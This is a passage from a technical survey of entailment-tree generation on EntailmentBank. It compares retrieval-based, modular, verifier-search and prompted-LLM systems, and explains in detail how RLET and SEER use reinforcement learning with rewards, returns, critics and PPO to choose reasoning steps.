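| EntailmentWriter, T5-11B | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| EntailmentWriter, T5-large | 33.5 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| IRGR | 32.1 | 21.8 | 11.5 |
| *METGEN* | 37.0 | 28.0 | 8.6 |
| NLProofS | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the same method can score quite differently when different teams implement it. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the single-pass method with T5-large and scored 27.1% on Task 2, compared with the published 20.9%. *METGEN* reported 23.2% with the same method and model size. Comparisons within one team's code are more reliable. Switching from a single pass to steps, with no other improvement, raised the score from 27.1% to 31.8% for Yang and colleagues and from 23.2% to 25.0% in *METGEN*.

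**Retrieving facts between steps.** A search based on the hypothesis alone tends to miss leaves deep in the tree. For example, a tree explaining why an astronaut needs the oxygen in a spacesuit backpack must include the fact that a human is a kind of animal, which shares almost no words with the hypothesis. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the leaves their retriever missed were on average 3.0 levels below the root, compared with 2.3 for those it retrieved.

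IRGR therefore searches again after each step, using the hypothesis and the latest step together as the query. A trained encoder turns the query and every sentence in the corpus into vectors, and the system picks the sentences whose vectors best match the query's. The first search has no previous step to use, so IRGR finds the first 15 facts using the hypothesis alone, then adds retrieved facts to the query to find more.

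On Task 3, IRGR scored 11.5%. Its score fell to 8.2% when it retrieved facts only once, and to 3.2% when it also stopped adding retrieved facts to the query. Nearly all of its advantage over EntailmentWriter therefore comes from retrieval. On the first two tasks, which need no retrieval, it did about as well as an EntailmentWriter model of the same size. It still produced no perfect Task 3 trees for questions whose gold trees have three or more steps.

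**Limiting each inference to its premises.** The modules in *METGEN* that write new sentences never receive the full input. Each handles one type of inference (substitution, conjunction or applying an if-then rule) and has a forward and a backward version. A forward module takes two premises and writes a conclusion, while a backward module takes a conclusion and one premise and writes the missing premise. In the Mars tree, for example, a backward module could take the hypothesis and the premise "mars is a planet in the solar system" and write that gravity causes the planets in the solar system to orbit the Sun. The system would then try to prove that sentence instead of the original hypothesis.

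A separate model, the controller, scores every possible step for relevance, given the target sentence and all the available facts. After the modules carry out the most promising steps, the controller scores the results by how close they seem to a finished tree. The system keeps the ten best partial results and continues from each.

Performance on Task 2 depends mostly on the controller. Replacing it with a simple rule based on sentence similarity lowered the score from 28.0% to 3.2%, mainly because the system could no longer keep out distractors. On Task 1, which has no distractors, the score fell only from 37.0% to 28.8%. Removing the backward modules lowered the Task 2 score by just one point. The controller can also make up for weak modules. Modules trained only on artificial examples got 44% of single steps right, compared with 81% after full training, but the system's Task 2 score fell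 only to 23.5%.

The modules largely kept steps from relying on premises from elsewhere in the input. Three students judged 100 steps from each system's Task 2 trees and found that 17% of EntailmentWriter's steps did this, compared with 2% of METGEN's. The share of valid steps rose from 38% with EntailmentWriter to 70% with METGEN. The official score understates this improvement because METGEN always combines exactly two premises. For 26% of the test questions, the gold tree has a step with three or more premises, so METGEN cannot match it perfectly even if its own tree is valid.

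**Checking steps during a search.** In NLProofS, a model called the prover proposes steps using the hypothesis and all the facts. A second model, the verifier, then rates each step from 0 to 1 using only its premises and conclusion. If the prover copies a date from the hypothesis into a conclusion, the verifier can detect that the premises don't support it. EntailmentBank contains no invalid steps, so Yang and colleagues generated some automatically to train the verifier. They deleted a premise, replaced one with a distractor or copied a premise as the conclusion.

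Each step's score is the average of the verifier's rating and the probability that the prover gave the step. Leaves have a score of 1. The score of a conclusion *u*, drawn by step *s* from premises *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, is

score(*u*) = min(score(*s*), score(*v*₁), …, score(*v*ₖ)).

The score of the hypothesis is therefore that of the lowest-scoring step beneath it. If a tree's two lower steps score 0.9 and 0.6 and its top step scores 0.8, the tree scores 0.6. If the search then finds another way to reach the conclusion of the 0.6 step, with a score of 0.85, the tree's score rises to 0.8. NLProofS starts from a tree that the prover generates without searching. It then repeatedly takes part of what it has built, uses the prover to generate other possible next steps and keeps those that improve a score, stopping when no score improves.

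On Task 2, the search raised the share of perfect matches from 31.8% to 33.3%, a gain within the usual variation between training runs. It seems to have improved validity more. Yang and colleagues judged 100 steps from each system and found 43% valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for their stepwise prover without search and 77% for the full system. With samples of this size, the difference between the last two could be partly due to chance. Replacing an invalid step with a valid one improves the official score only if the new step also matches the gold tree.

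The main bottleneck was proposing the right steps. On the development questions, Yang and colleagues added the correct (gold) steps to the prover's suggestions, which raised the score from 37.1% to 66.3%. Making the verifier always give gold steps the top rating added only 0.8 points, because the verifier can choose only from the steps the prover proposes.

Results on EntailmentBank understate the value of a verifier because all the dataset's hypotheses are meant to be true. Yang and colleagues also tested NLProofS on RuleTaker, a set of simple artificial problems in which a hypothesis may be provable, disprovable or neither. The full system classified 99.3% of the hypotheses correctly, compared with 64.3% for the version without search or verifier. The prover had learned only from valid steps, so its scores were a poor guide to whether a hypothesis could be proved. This would be a serious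 weakness in a system that has to choose between a right answer and several wrong ones.

### How early errors spread

These systems learn individual steps from pieces of gold trees. For each gold step, the training input for NLProofS's prover contains the gold conclusions beneath that step and sometimes others from elsewhere in the tree, but never a wrong one. When the prover builds its own tree, it continues from its own conclusions. After a mistake, its input includes a wrong conclusion, which never happened in training, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too. A single-pass model has the same problem, because the earlier tokens in the formula come from the gold tree during training but from the model itself in use.

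Recovering from a false conclusion is hard. In the dark room example, once the tree contains the false conclusion that the person outside can see the one inside, a valid continuation has to ignore it and start again from the leaves. Gold trees contain no examples of abandoning a conclusion, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn to do this.

In IRGR, mistakes can also spread through retrieval. The latest step is part of the next query, so a wrong conclusion can bring in the wrong facts. When Ribeiro and colleagues used the gold tree's conclusions as queries, repeated retrieval fetched all the needed facts for 51.5% of questions. They describe this as an upper bound, since the generator may not write those conclusions. The generator was also trained on inputs containing only gold premises, but in use it gets whatever the retriever finds. IRGR removes each fact from the input once a step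 has used it, so a fact used in a bad step may not be there when the next step needs it.

The other two systems, METGEN and NLProofS, limit the damage from bad steps. METGEN's controller is trained on examples that include both right and wrong conclusions generated by its modules, so it learns to rank faulty partial trees lower. NLProofS uses a search that can replace a bad step with a better one, but its prover still learns only from gold steps. Neither system learns from the quality of its own finished trees.

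### Trees from large language models

A large language model can write entailment trees without special training if its prompt contains a few examples. In October 2022, Yang and colleagues gave two OpenAI models seven worked examples each and tested them on the Task 2 development questions. GPT-3 matched 12.3% of the gold trees and Codex 14.4%, compared with 37.1% for NLProofS. These models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

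*An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* combines a prompted model with smaller trained models to answer questions about text, tables and images. GPT-3.5 splits the question into simpler questions, and an image model answers those about pictures. The answers become the facts for the tree. GPT-3.5 first writes the tree's structure using only labels, then fills in each intermediate conclusion from the sentences directly beneath it, which should reduce leaks. The root is a placeholder because the answer isn't known yet. Smaller models then select the relevant facts and predict an answer, and GPT-3.5 uses both to revise the tree.

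On MultimodalQA, one of the two test sets, the system got exactly the right answer to 68.2% of questions with the tree and 65.3% without it. Ten volunteers each checked 50 questions from the other set, WebQA, and accepted about 86% of the reasoning paths. But only about 1% of WebQA's questions need three or more steps, so this shows little about large trees.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a much harder task in *ARCHE*. They gave ten models the introductions of 70 scientific articles, along with points from the abstracts of the works cited, and asked for a tree leading to each article's central idea. The models had to label every step as deduction, induction (generalising from cases) or abduction (proposing an explanation for an observation). Each type required a particular pair of premises. A deduction, for example, needed a general rule and a case that falls under it.

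There were no gold trees, so three language models voted on whether each step was sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its "thinking" mode, had the highest share of correct steps, at 41.4%. Claude Opus 4 covered the largest share of key concepts, at 69.7%, but only 24.2% of its steps were correct. Depending on the model, 53% to 83% of first drafts broke the structural rules and went back for repair.

These results partly measure whether models can follow an unusual format, because a step with the wrong labels was marked incorrect even if its content was right. Grok 3 got 74% to 87% of its correctly formatted steps right, depending on the type of inference, but scored only 33.1% overall, so more than half of its steps must have been badly formatted. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, scoring 57% to 63% on correctly formatted steps and 15.8% overall. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current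 models may do considerably better on both format and content.

Missing and irrelevant premises also cause problems in formal settings. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on proofs in OWL, a formal language for defining concepts and their relations. The models did well overall but much worse when the logic was complex, the input contained noisy axioms, or a premise was missing. Everyday arguments often leave premises out. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) has a language model fill such gaps with one or six intermediate steps, which a program then translates into logic. The prompt specifies whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it, so the model, like EntailmentBank's annotators, justifies a verdict it already has.

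Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chains to Graphs*, instead trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to write a graph of its reasoning before answering. For training, GPT-4o wrote several graphs for each of about 10,000 logic questions and merged each question's graphs into one. Llama's average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 43.3% to 61.0%.

The gains were very uneven. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 57.5% on AIW, a set of short reasoning problems, but only from 31.3% to 31.7% on AR-LSAT, a set of harder logic problems. Some scores may also reflect how the test was run. On the mathematics questions, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 39% and the older GPT-4o scored 81%, which is hard to explain by ability alone.

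Higher accuracy doesn't show that the graphs are valid either. Chen and colleagues kept a training graph only if it led to the correct answer. This filter doesn't check the steps, so a graph with a bad inference passes if its answer is right, and the model then learns to imitate it.

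## Tree building as a sequence of decisions

A system that imitates gold trees learns which step the annotators took, but gets no feedback on the results of its own choices. Reinforcement learning can provide that feedback. The system builds a whole tree, gets a score for each step, and adjusts to make the choices that led to good scores more likely. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) were the first to train a tree builder this way, in *RLET*, which is also the name of their system.

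### Learning from rewards

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two ways to train a program that has to choose one action after another. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task and the program learns to copy the demonstration. In reinforcement learning, the expert evaluates the program's actions, giving positive numbers for good ones and negative numbers for bad ones.

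In a board game, for example, imitation means studying the moves of strong players. With reinforcement, the program plays whole games itself and may get no feedback until it wins or loses. It then has to work out which of its moves led to the result.

The *state* is the situation in which the program has to choose, such as the position in a board game. An *action* is one of the available choices. The *policy* is the rule that gives each available action a probability. After each action, the program receives a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions.

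An action's own reward is a poor guide to its worth, because the action can matter for what it makes possible later. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with each usually multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

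A *Markov decision process* describes such a problem mathematically. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and a transition function that gives the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the program got there.

### A tree as a trajectory

In RLET, the state is the set of sentences that no step has used yet. At first it contains all the facts in the input. An action picks two sentences, and a separate model, the generator, combines them into a conclusion. The transition removes the two sentences from the state and adds the conclusion. With the four leaves of the Mars tree, one trajectory is:

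```
state 1: sent4, sent20, sent21, sent23    action: sent21 & sent23
state 2: sent4, sent20, int1              action: sent4 & sent20
state 3: int1, int2                       action: int1 & int2
state 4: hypothesis
```

Each step reduces the number of sentences by one, so a tree with *n* leaves takes *n* − 1 steps. In this example, there are six possible pairs in the first state, three in the second and one in the third, which makes 18 possible trajectories. They produce only 15 different trees, because some trees can be built in more than one order. The Mars tree is one of these, since the step about gravity could also come first. A policy that chose pairs at random would build the gold tree one time in nine.

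On Task 1, where every fact belongs in the tree, RLET continues until it has used them all. The last step always has the hypothesis as its conclusion, whether or not the premises support it. On Tasks 2 and 3, the policy has an extra action that ends the tree, and a separate model filters the facts before building starts. On Task 2, this model keeps only five of the 25 sentences. This reduces the first choice from 300 pairs to ten, but it also means RLET cannot reproduce any gold tree with six or more leaves.

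The policy uses DeBERTa, a language model that reads text and turns it into numbers instead of writing more text. For each available pair, DeBERTa reads the hypothesis followed by the two sentences, and a small network on top of it outputs a score *b*. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(*a*ᵢ | *s*) = exp(*b*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*b*ⱼ)

If the three pairs in state 2 have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, RLET samples a pair according to these probabilities, so it sometimes picks one that currently has a low score and can learn that it works well. The probabilities also show how strongly the policy preferred each step, which Liu and colleagues consider an advantage over models that write the whole tree at once.

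A pair's score depends only on the hypothesis and the two sentences in the pair. The rest of the state affects the pair's probability only through the sum in the denominator. The policy therefore can't account for whether using a fact now would leave another fact with nothing to combine with.

### Rewards and returns

RLET assigns rewards once the trajectory is complete. It first pairs each conclusion with the gold conclusion whose leaves overlap most with its own, as the official scoring program does. A step's reward is 1 if its premises exactly match those of the paired gold step, and −1 otherwise.

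The pairing matters because RLET can join only two sentences at a time. Suppose the gold tree combines three leaves into one conclusion and then adds a fourth leaf to reach the hypothesis. RLET needs two steps to combine the first three leaves, and both get −1. But the second step's conclusion has the same three leaves as the gold conclusion, so the program treats the two conclusions as the same sentence. The last step, which adds the fourth leaf, then gets 1 instead of the −1 it would get without the pairing.

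The return of step *k* in a trajectory of *K* steps is

*R*ₖ = *r*ₖ + γ*r*ₖ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₖ₊₂ + … + γᴷ⁻ᵏ*r*ᴷ.

The paper writes this as a sum over *i* from *k* to *K*, but the *r*ₖ inside the sum must be a misprint for *r*ᵢ. Taken literally, the formula would multiply a step's own reward by a constant and ignore all later rewards, but the surrounding text describes a return that accumulates over the later steps.

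The two-step tree about eruptions blocking sunlight gives a simple case. Suppose that on Task 2 the policy first combines two distractors, then ignores the result and takes both gold steps. The rewards are −1, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

- first step: −1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.71
- second step: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9
- third step: 1

The table compares this trajectory with two for the Mars question. One builds the gold tree, and the other builds the rearranged tree, in which the statement that Mars orbits the Sun comes before any statement about gravity.

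| Trajectory | Rewards | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Mars tree | 1, 1, 1 | 2.71, 1.9, 1 |
| Eruptions tree after a wasted step | −1, 1, 1 | 0.71, 1.9, 1 |
| Rearranged Mars tree | 1, −1, −1 | −0.71, −1.9, −1 |

The first step of the rearranged tree matches the one in the gold tree, but its return is negative because the next two steps differ from those the annotators chose. Most people would accept those two steps. Like the official metric, the reward penalizes acceptable steps that differ from the gold tree, and this affects what the model learns as well as how it scores.

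### How the policy changes

Imitation learning can compare each choice directly with the correct one. Here the program only has returns for the choices it happened to make, and nobody has told it what the best choice would have been. *Policy gradient* methods deal with this by sampling. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, studied policies with their own adjustable parameters θ, which training moves in the direction that increases the expected reward. RLET follows them. It samples *N* trajectories and estimates that direction as

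∇*J*(θ) ≈ (1/*N*) Σₙ Σₖ *R*ₖ⁽ⁿ⁾ ∇ log π(*a*ₖ⁽ⁿ⁾ | *s*ₖ⁽ⁿ⁾).

The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. The update multiplies this term by the return, so the action becomes more likely if the return is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this type, in the same way.

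In the example with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, suppose the policy picks the second pair and the step's return is 1.9. The formula raises that pair's score in proportion to 1.9 × 0.76, where 0.76 is the probability that the policy would have chosen another pair. It lowers the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities. For the same positive return, a less probable choice therefore changes the policy more. All the scores come from the same DeBERTa parameters, so the update also changes the scores of similar pairs in other questions.

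An update from a single trajectory can make a bad step more likely. It does so for the wasted step in the table, which has a return of 0.71. Liu and colleagues see some of this leniency as a strength, because a lower step that doesn't match the gold tree exactly gets a milder penalty if good steps follow.

Over many samples, updates that favor the right step tend to outweigh those that favor the wasted one. Starting the eruptions tree with the right step gives a return of 1.9, which produces a stronger update than the wasted step's 0.71. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making the right step more likely leaves less probability for the others. On average, the wasted step becomes less likely whenever the policy's average return from that state is above 0.71. With few samples, however, the updates are noisy.

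A standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual return from that state, so that an action becomes more likely only if it did better than usual. RLET does not use a baseline. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its gradients can vary a lot and that the results are sensitive to the training settings. They tried discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, and 0.99 worked better.

### Starting from the gold trees

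Reinforcement learning works badly if the policy starts by choosing at random. For the Mars question with all 25 sentences, only two of the 300 possible first pairs match a gold step, so nearly every early reward would be −1 and the policy would have little to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore first train the policy by imitation, on pairs taken from single steps of the gold trees, and then train it further with reinforcement learning.

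They also use *scheduled sampling*, which Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) developed in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* for models that write one token at a time. It trains a model to continue from its own mistakes, which ordinary imitation doesn't do. Before each token, the program randomly gives the model either the correct previous token or the model's own guess. At first it nearly always gives the correct token, but it gives the guess more often as training goes on.

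The gradual change is important. Scheduled sampling raised the score from 89.5 to 92.1 on a measure of how closely image captions match those written by people. A model that had to continue from its own guesses throughout training scored only 49.7.

RLET applies the idea to whole steps. Its sampling ratio falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.5. If the ratio means the same thing as in the work of Bengio and colleagues, half the steps still come from the gold trees at the end of training. Using gold steps protects the policy from long runs of its own errors, but it departs from the policy gradient formula, which assumes that the policy chose every step.

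### Joining sentences with "and"

Liu and colleagues used BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, to write the conclusion after each action. They trained it to write one from two premises, but it often repeated one premise and dropped the other. The state then lacked the dropped fact, which made the later steps harder for the policy to learn.

By default, RLET joins the two premises with "and" during training. In the Mars tree, the first conclusion becomes "mars is a kind of planet and mars is located in the solar system". This is barely an inference, and higher in the tree the conclusion becomes a list of all the leaves below it. But joining the premises loses no information and takes almost no computation. Once RLET has chosen the whole structure of a tree, BART writes proper conclusions for the reader.

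Liu and colleagues also trained a version with a better generator, the T5 modules from *METGEN*. On single gold steps, 81% of the T5 conclusions were close enough to the annotators' wording to count as correct, compared with 77% for BART. However, the finished trees were no better. The version trained with T5 scored 34.0%, 25.4% and 6.5% Overall AllCorrect on the three tasks, compared with 34.8%, 25.7% and 6.9% for the version trained with "and".

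The reward helps explain this result because it depends on which sentences a step combines and which leaves lie beneath them, not on how the conclusion is worded. The policy needs only the information each sentence carries, and a joined sentence contains all of it.

BART receives only the two premises, so the hypothesis can't leak into an intermediate conclusion. But the conclusions a reader sees play no part in choosing the steps, and reinforcement learning does nothing to make those conclusions follow from their premises.

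### What reinforcement learning added

The table shows Overall AllCorrect in percent for versions of RLET, averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues tested some versions only on Task 1.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLET, trained with "and" | 34.8 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| The same, without pairing conclusions before the reward | 34.6 | | |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 33.0 | | |
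| RLET, trained with the T5 generator | 34.0 | 25.4 | 6.5 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 32.7 | 16.2 | 3.4 |

On Task 1, reinforcement learning raised the score from 33.0% to 34.8%, a gain of about six of the 340 test trees. A gain this small could easily change with another set of questions. The pairing of conclusions, which the paper presents as a central part of the design, accounts for less than one tree.

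The gain on Task 2 is much larger. With the T5 generator, the score rose from 16.2% to 25.4%, an increase of about 31 trees. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the average quality of the leaves (leaf F1 was 80.8% without it and 80.4% with it), but the share of trees with exactly the right leaves rose from 29.6% to 37.7%.

A likely reason is that the policy got better at deciding when to stop. On Task 1 it never has to make this decision, because the number of leaves fixes the number of steps. On Task 2, stopping one step too early or too late makes an otherwise perfect tree incorrect. A model trained only on separate steps gets little practice judging whether a tree is complete. The rewards cover the whole tree, so the policy loses a point for an extra step and fails to earn one for a missing step.

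The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, though. The versions without reinforcement learning skipped that stage of training, which also included scheduled sampling and up to 20 more passes through the data, so some of the gain may come from those.

RLET scored slightly lower than the largest EntailmentWriter on Task 1, about the same on Task 2 and clearly higher on Task 3. Its policy has 184 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as that EntailmentWriter, although the filter and generator add several hundred million more. On Tasks 1 and 2, RLET scored lower than METGEN and NLProofS, which use no reinforcement learning. Using the facts IRGR retrieved for Task 3, RLET scored 11.5%, the same as IRGR. Better retrieval therefore improved Task 3 scores more than reinforcement learning did.

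Liu and colleagues also trained a version of RLET for Task 1 using only questions with at most four facts, which contain 36% of the training steps. This version chose steps as well as the baselines trained on all the data. They also found that reinforcement learning helped more on longer trees, where each choice affects more later ones.

### Limits of the design

Like *METGEN*, RLET combines only two sentences at a time, so it can't match the 26% of test trees that contain a larger step, even if its own tree is valid. Liu and colleagues checked the structure of 50 Task 1 trees by hand and found that 76% allowed valid reasoning, compared with 70% for the largest EntailmentWriter, a difference of only three trees. The automatic figures were 48% and 44%.

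The restriction also affects training. In the iron nail example, the gold tree combines three leaves in one step. RLET can build three different trees from those leaves, and every step in all of them receives a reward of −1. The returns are the same whatever the policy does, so the question provides no useful training signal and only adds noise.

RLET removes a sentence from the state after using it, so each sentence can appear only once in the tree. This limits the number of pairs, but an explanation may need the same fact in two places. Liu and colleagues report that the rule lowers Overall AllCorrect by 9.4%, without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a share of the score.

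**The policy has to score every pair.** With *n* sentences there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and DeBERTa has to read each one together with the hypothesis, so doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the work. *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), whose policy writes out its chosen premises directly, reports 3.9 seconds per tree for its own system and 9.3 for RLET. Hardware may explain part of the difference, because Chen, Tang and colleagues used faster graphics processors than Liu and colleagues.

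The problem is manageable if each step combines only two sentences. A pair's score doesn't depend on the rest of the state, so a finished system could reuse most scores from one step to the next. Steps that combine more sentences would be harder to add, since 25 sentences contain 2,300 possible groups of three.

The reward only measures agreement with the annotators. *Natural Logic at the Core* (2025) instead computes rewards using natural logic, which draws inferences from the wording of sentences without translating them into formulas. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier systems on EntailmentBank.

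## Assigning credit along the branches of a tree

RLET adds up rewards in the order the policy took the steps, but steps on separate branches of a tree have no natural order. In the Mars tree, the step about gravity can come before or after the step about Mars. The return of the first step includes the reward of the second, even though neither conclusion supports the other.

Suppose that steps A and B each supply a premise for step C. A and C earn a reward of 1, and B earns −1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are:

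| Step | Reward | Return in the order A, B, C | Return in the order B, A, C | Return along the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| B | −1 | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the order A, B, C, the return of B is −1 + 0.95 × 1 = −0.05, and that of A is 1 + 0.95 × (−0.05) ≈ 0.95. Swapping A and B produces the same tree but raises the return of B to 0.85, because the reward for A now comes after it. Starting with the wrong step therefore has almost as high a return as starting with the right one. This is correct in a sense, since the policy takes both steps either way, but it gives the policy little guidance about which step to avoid.

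The last column counts only a step's own reward and the rewards of the steps that build on its conclusion. A now scores 2 points more than B in either order. This return also has a weakness, because branches can compete for facts. If A uses a fact that the other branch needs, A's return reflects the harm to that branch only through C's reward.

### SEER's policy and rewards

SEER, the system of Chen, Tang and colleagues, calculates the return along the structure of the tree. Its state consists of the hypothesis, the steps taken so far and the sentences that no step has used. The policy is a T5-large model that takes the state as text and generates the next action, which is either the labels of the premises to combine or the word "End". An action can list more than two premises, so SEER can match gold trees that contain larger steps, which RLET and METGEN cannot. During training, the policy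 generates its *k* most likely actions, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and samples one of them.

A second T5-large model writes each conclusion. It comes from FAME, a 2023 system that learns single steps from gold trees and plans by exploring many possible continuations. SEER's reinforcement learning doesn't change this model. The process stops when the policy writes "End", when a conclusion is close enough in meaning to the hypothesis, or after 20 steps.

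SEER then takes the last conclusion as the root and works back through its premises to recover the tree. Some steps may turn out not to belong to it, and SEER treats these as redundant. The rewards are:

- 1 if the conclusion rests on exactly the same leaves as a gold conclusion or the hypothesis
- −0.5 if the step is redundant
- −1 otherwise

RLET gives redundant steps the full penalty of −1. Chen, Tang and colleagues argue that this discourages the policy from exploring, since a redundant step doesn't harm the finished tree.

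SEER's rule for correct steps is also more lenient than RLET's, since it requires only the same leaves as a gold step, not the same premises. In the rearranged Mars tree, the last step rests on all four gold leaves, so the three rewards are 1, −1 and 1 instead of RLET's 1, −1 and −1. The two-step tree about the iron nail gets −1 and 1, where RLET gives −1 twice. SEER still penalizes the valid middle step in the first tree and the valid first step in the second, because the annotators didn't use those steps.

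The pattern of rewards in the A, B, C example can arise in the same way. Suppose the gold tree adds two leaves directly to the conclusion of A, but the policy first combines those leaves with each other in step B. B may be a reasonable step, but its conclusion matches nothing in the gold tree, while C ends up with the right leaves.

### The structure-based return

The *parent* of a step is the step that uses its conclusion as a premise. SEER's return for step *t* is

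*Ĝ*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ · (1/|*P*(*s*ₜ)|) · Σ *V*(*s*ⱼ),

where *P*(*s*ₜ) is the set of parents, the sum runs over them, and *V*(*s*ⱼ) estimates the return from the state in which the policy took the parent step. In a tree, each step below the top has one parent, so the formula reduces to *r*ₜ + γ*V*(parent). A redundant step has no parent in the tree, so SEER uses the next step in time instead.

One of the paper's examples is a failed attempt to show that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. The first step correctly concludes that the northern hemisphere is a kind of place. Adding the fact that a place in summer has the most sunlight would have finished the argument, but the policy turned to June and the North Pole. The table gives both kinds of return, assuming for simplicity that *V* is exactly right:

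| Step | Conclusion | Reward | Chained return | Structure-based return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The northern hemisphere is a kind of place | 1 | −1.26 | 0.05 |
| 2 | The northern hemisphere tilts toward the sun in June (from two leaves) | −1 | −2.38 | −1.95 |
| 3 | The North Pole has the most sunlight in summer | −0.5 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| 4 | The northern hemisphere tilts toward the sun in June (from steps 1 and 2) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

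The chained return penalizes the first step for every later error, whereas the structure-based return penalizes it only for step 4, which used its conclusion.

Redundant steps can still get high returns despite contributing nothing, because their returns are calculated in time order. If the next step has a value of 1.95, a redundant step before it gets a return of −0.5 + 0.95 × 1.95 ≈ 1.35.

### The critic and PPO

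The estimates *V* come from a second trained model, the *critic*. It consists of the T5-large encoder followed by a small network that outputs one number, the expected return from a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and *Ĝ*ₜ.

The critic also supplies the baseline that RLET lacks. SEER updates the policy according to the *advantage*,

*Â*ₜ = *Ĝ*ₜ − *V*(*s*ₜ),

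which is positive only if a step did better than the critic expected. This helps with redundant steps. If the critic expected 1.95 before the step with a return of 1.35, the advantage is −0.6, and the step becomes less likely.

Relying on the critic makes the branches less separate than the tables suggest. When the policy takes step C, the state already includes the conclusion of B, so B may lower the critic's estimate for C, which also lowers the return of A. Chen, Tang and colleagues emphasize that equivalent trajectories get the same returns, but this holds only if the critic's value for a state doesn't depend on the order of the earlier steps.

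SEER changes its policy using *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, a method from 2017. An ordinary policy gradient update can change a policy drastically after a few lucky or unlucky samples. SEER also goes through each batch of trajectories twice, and by the second pass the policy is no longer quite the one that produced them. PPO limits how far the policy can profitably move from the old one. For each action it computes the ratio

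ρₜ = π_new(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_old(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

and training maximizes the average of

min(ρₜ*Â*ₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *Â*ₜ) + β*H*.

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. SEER sets ε to 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action with a probability of 30% and the advantage is positive. Raising the probability to 36% increases the objective, but raising it further does not. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 24%. When the policy has moved the wrong way, for example by making a bad action more likely, taking the minimum selects the term with the unclipped ratio, so the full penalty remains.

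The last term, *H*, is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over several actions. This term has a small weight, β = 0.0001, and encourages the policy to keep trying alternatives. Like RLET, SEER first learns by imitation. It makes 20 passes over single gold steps.

### How much SEER gained

The table shows Overall AllCorrect in percent. The GPT-4 figure is the best of three ways of prompting the model.

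| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLET | 34.8 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| NLProofS | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| FAME | | | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | | | 11.0 |
| SEER | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 |

SEER has the highest score on every task, but the leads are small. One percentage point is between three and four of the 340 test trees. SEER leads NLProofS by about six trees on Task 1 and five on Task 2. On Task 3, it leads FAME by about three trees, which is the fairest comparison because SEER uses FAME's retriever and conclusion writer.

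SEER's lead over RLET is much larger, at 5.8, 9.0 and 6.0 points, but the return is not the only difference between the two systems. SEER also has a larger policy model, can combine any number of premises and, on Task 3, uses a different retriever.

SEER's choice of steps improved more than its overall score. On Task 1, SEER got every step right in 52.6% of trees, compared with 42.3% for NLProofS, a difference of about 35 trees. Most of this lead disappears in the overall score because many trees with the right steps contain a conclusion that the scoring program rejects. Better training for the conclusion writer might get some of these trees accepted, though the program also rejects some good conclusions.

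The GPT-4 result is of limited use today. Chen, Tang and colleagues used a version from November 2023 and gave it three examples. They also told it to combine two sentences per step, so if it followed that instruction, it could not match gold trees with steps that combine more than two.

They also removed parts of SEER one at a time on Task 3:

| Version | Overall AllCorrect |
|---|---|
| Full system | 12.9 |
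| Redundant steps get −1 | 12.3 |
| Chained return | 11.1 |
| No reinforcement learning | 9.1 |

Reinforcement learning added 3.8 points, or about 13 trees. With the chained return it added only 2.0, so following the tree accounts for almost half the gain, or six trees. This 1.8-point difference is as large as the standard error of a score of about 12% on 340 questions. Testing both versions on the same questions removes some of the uncertainty, but the result is still suggestive at best. The milder penalty for redundant steps added only two trees. Removing that penalty altogether appeared to do more harm than doubling it.

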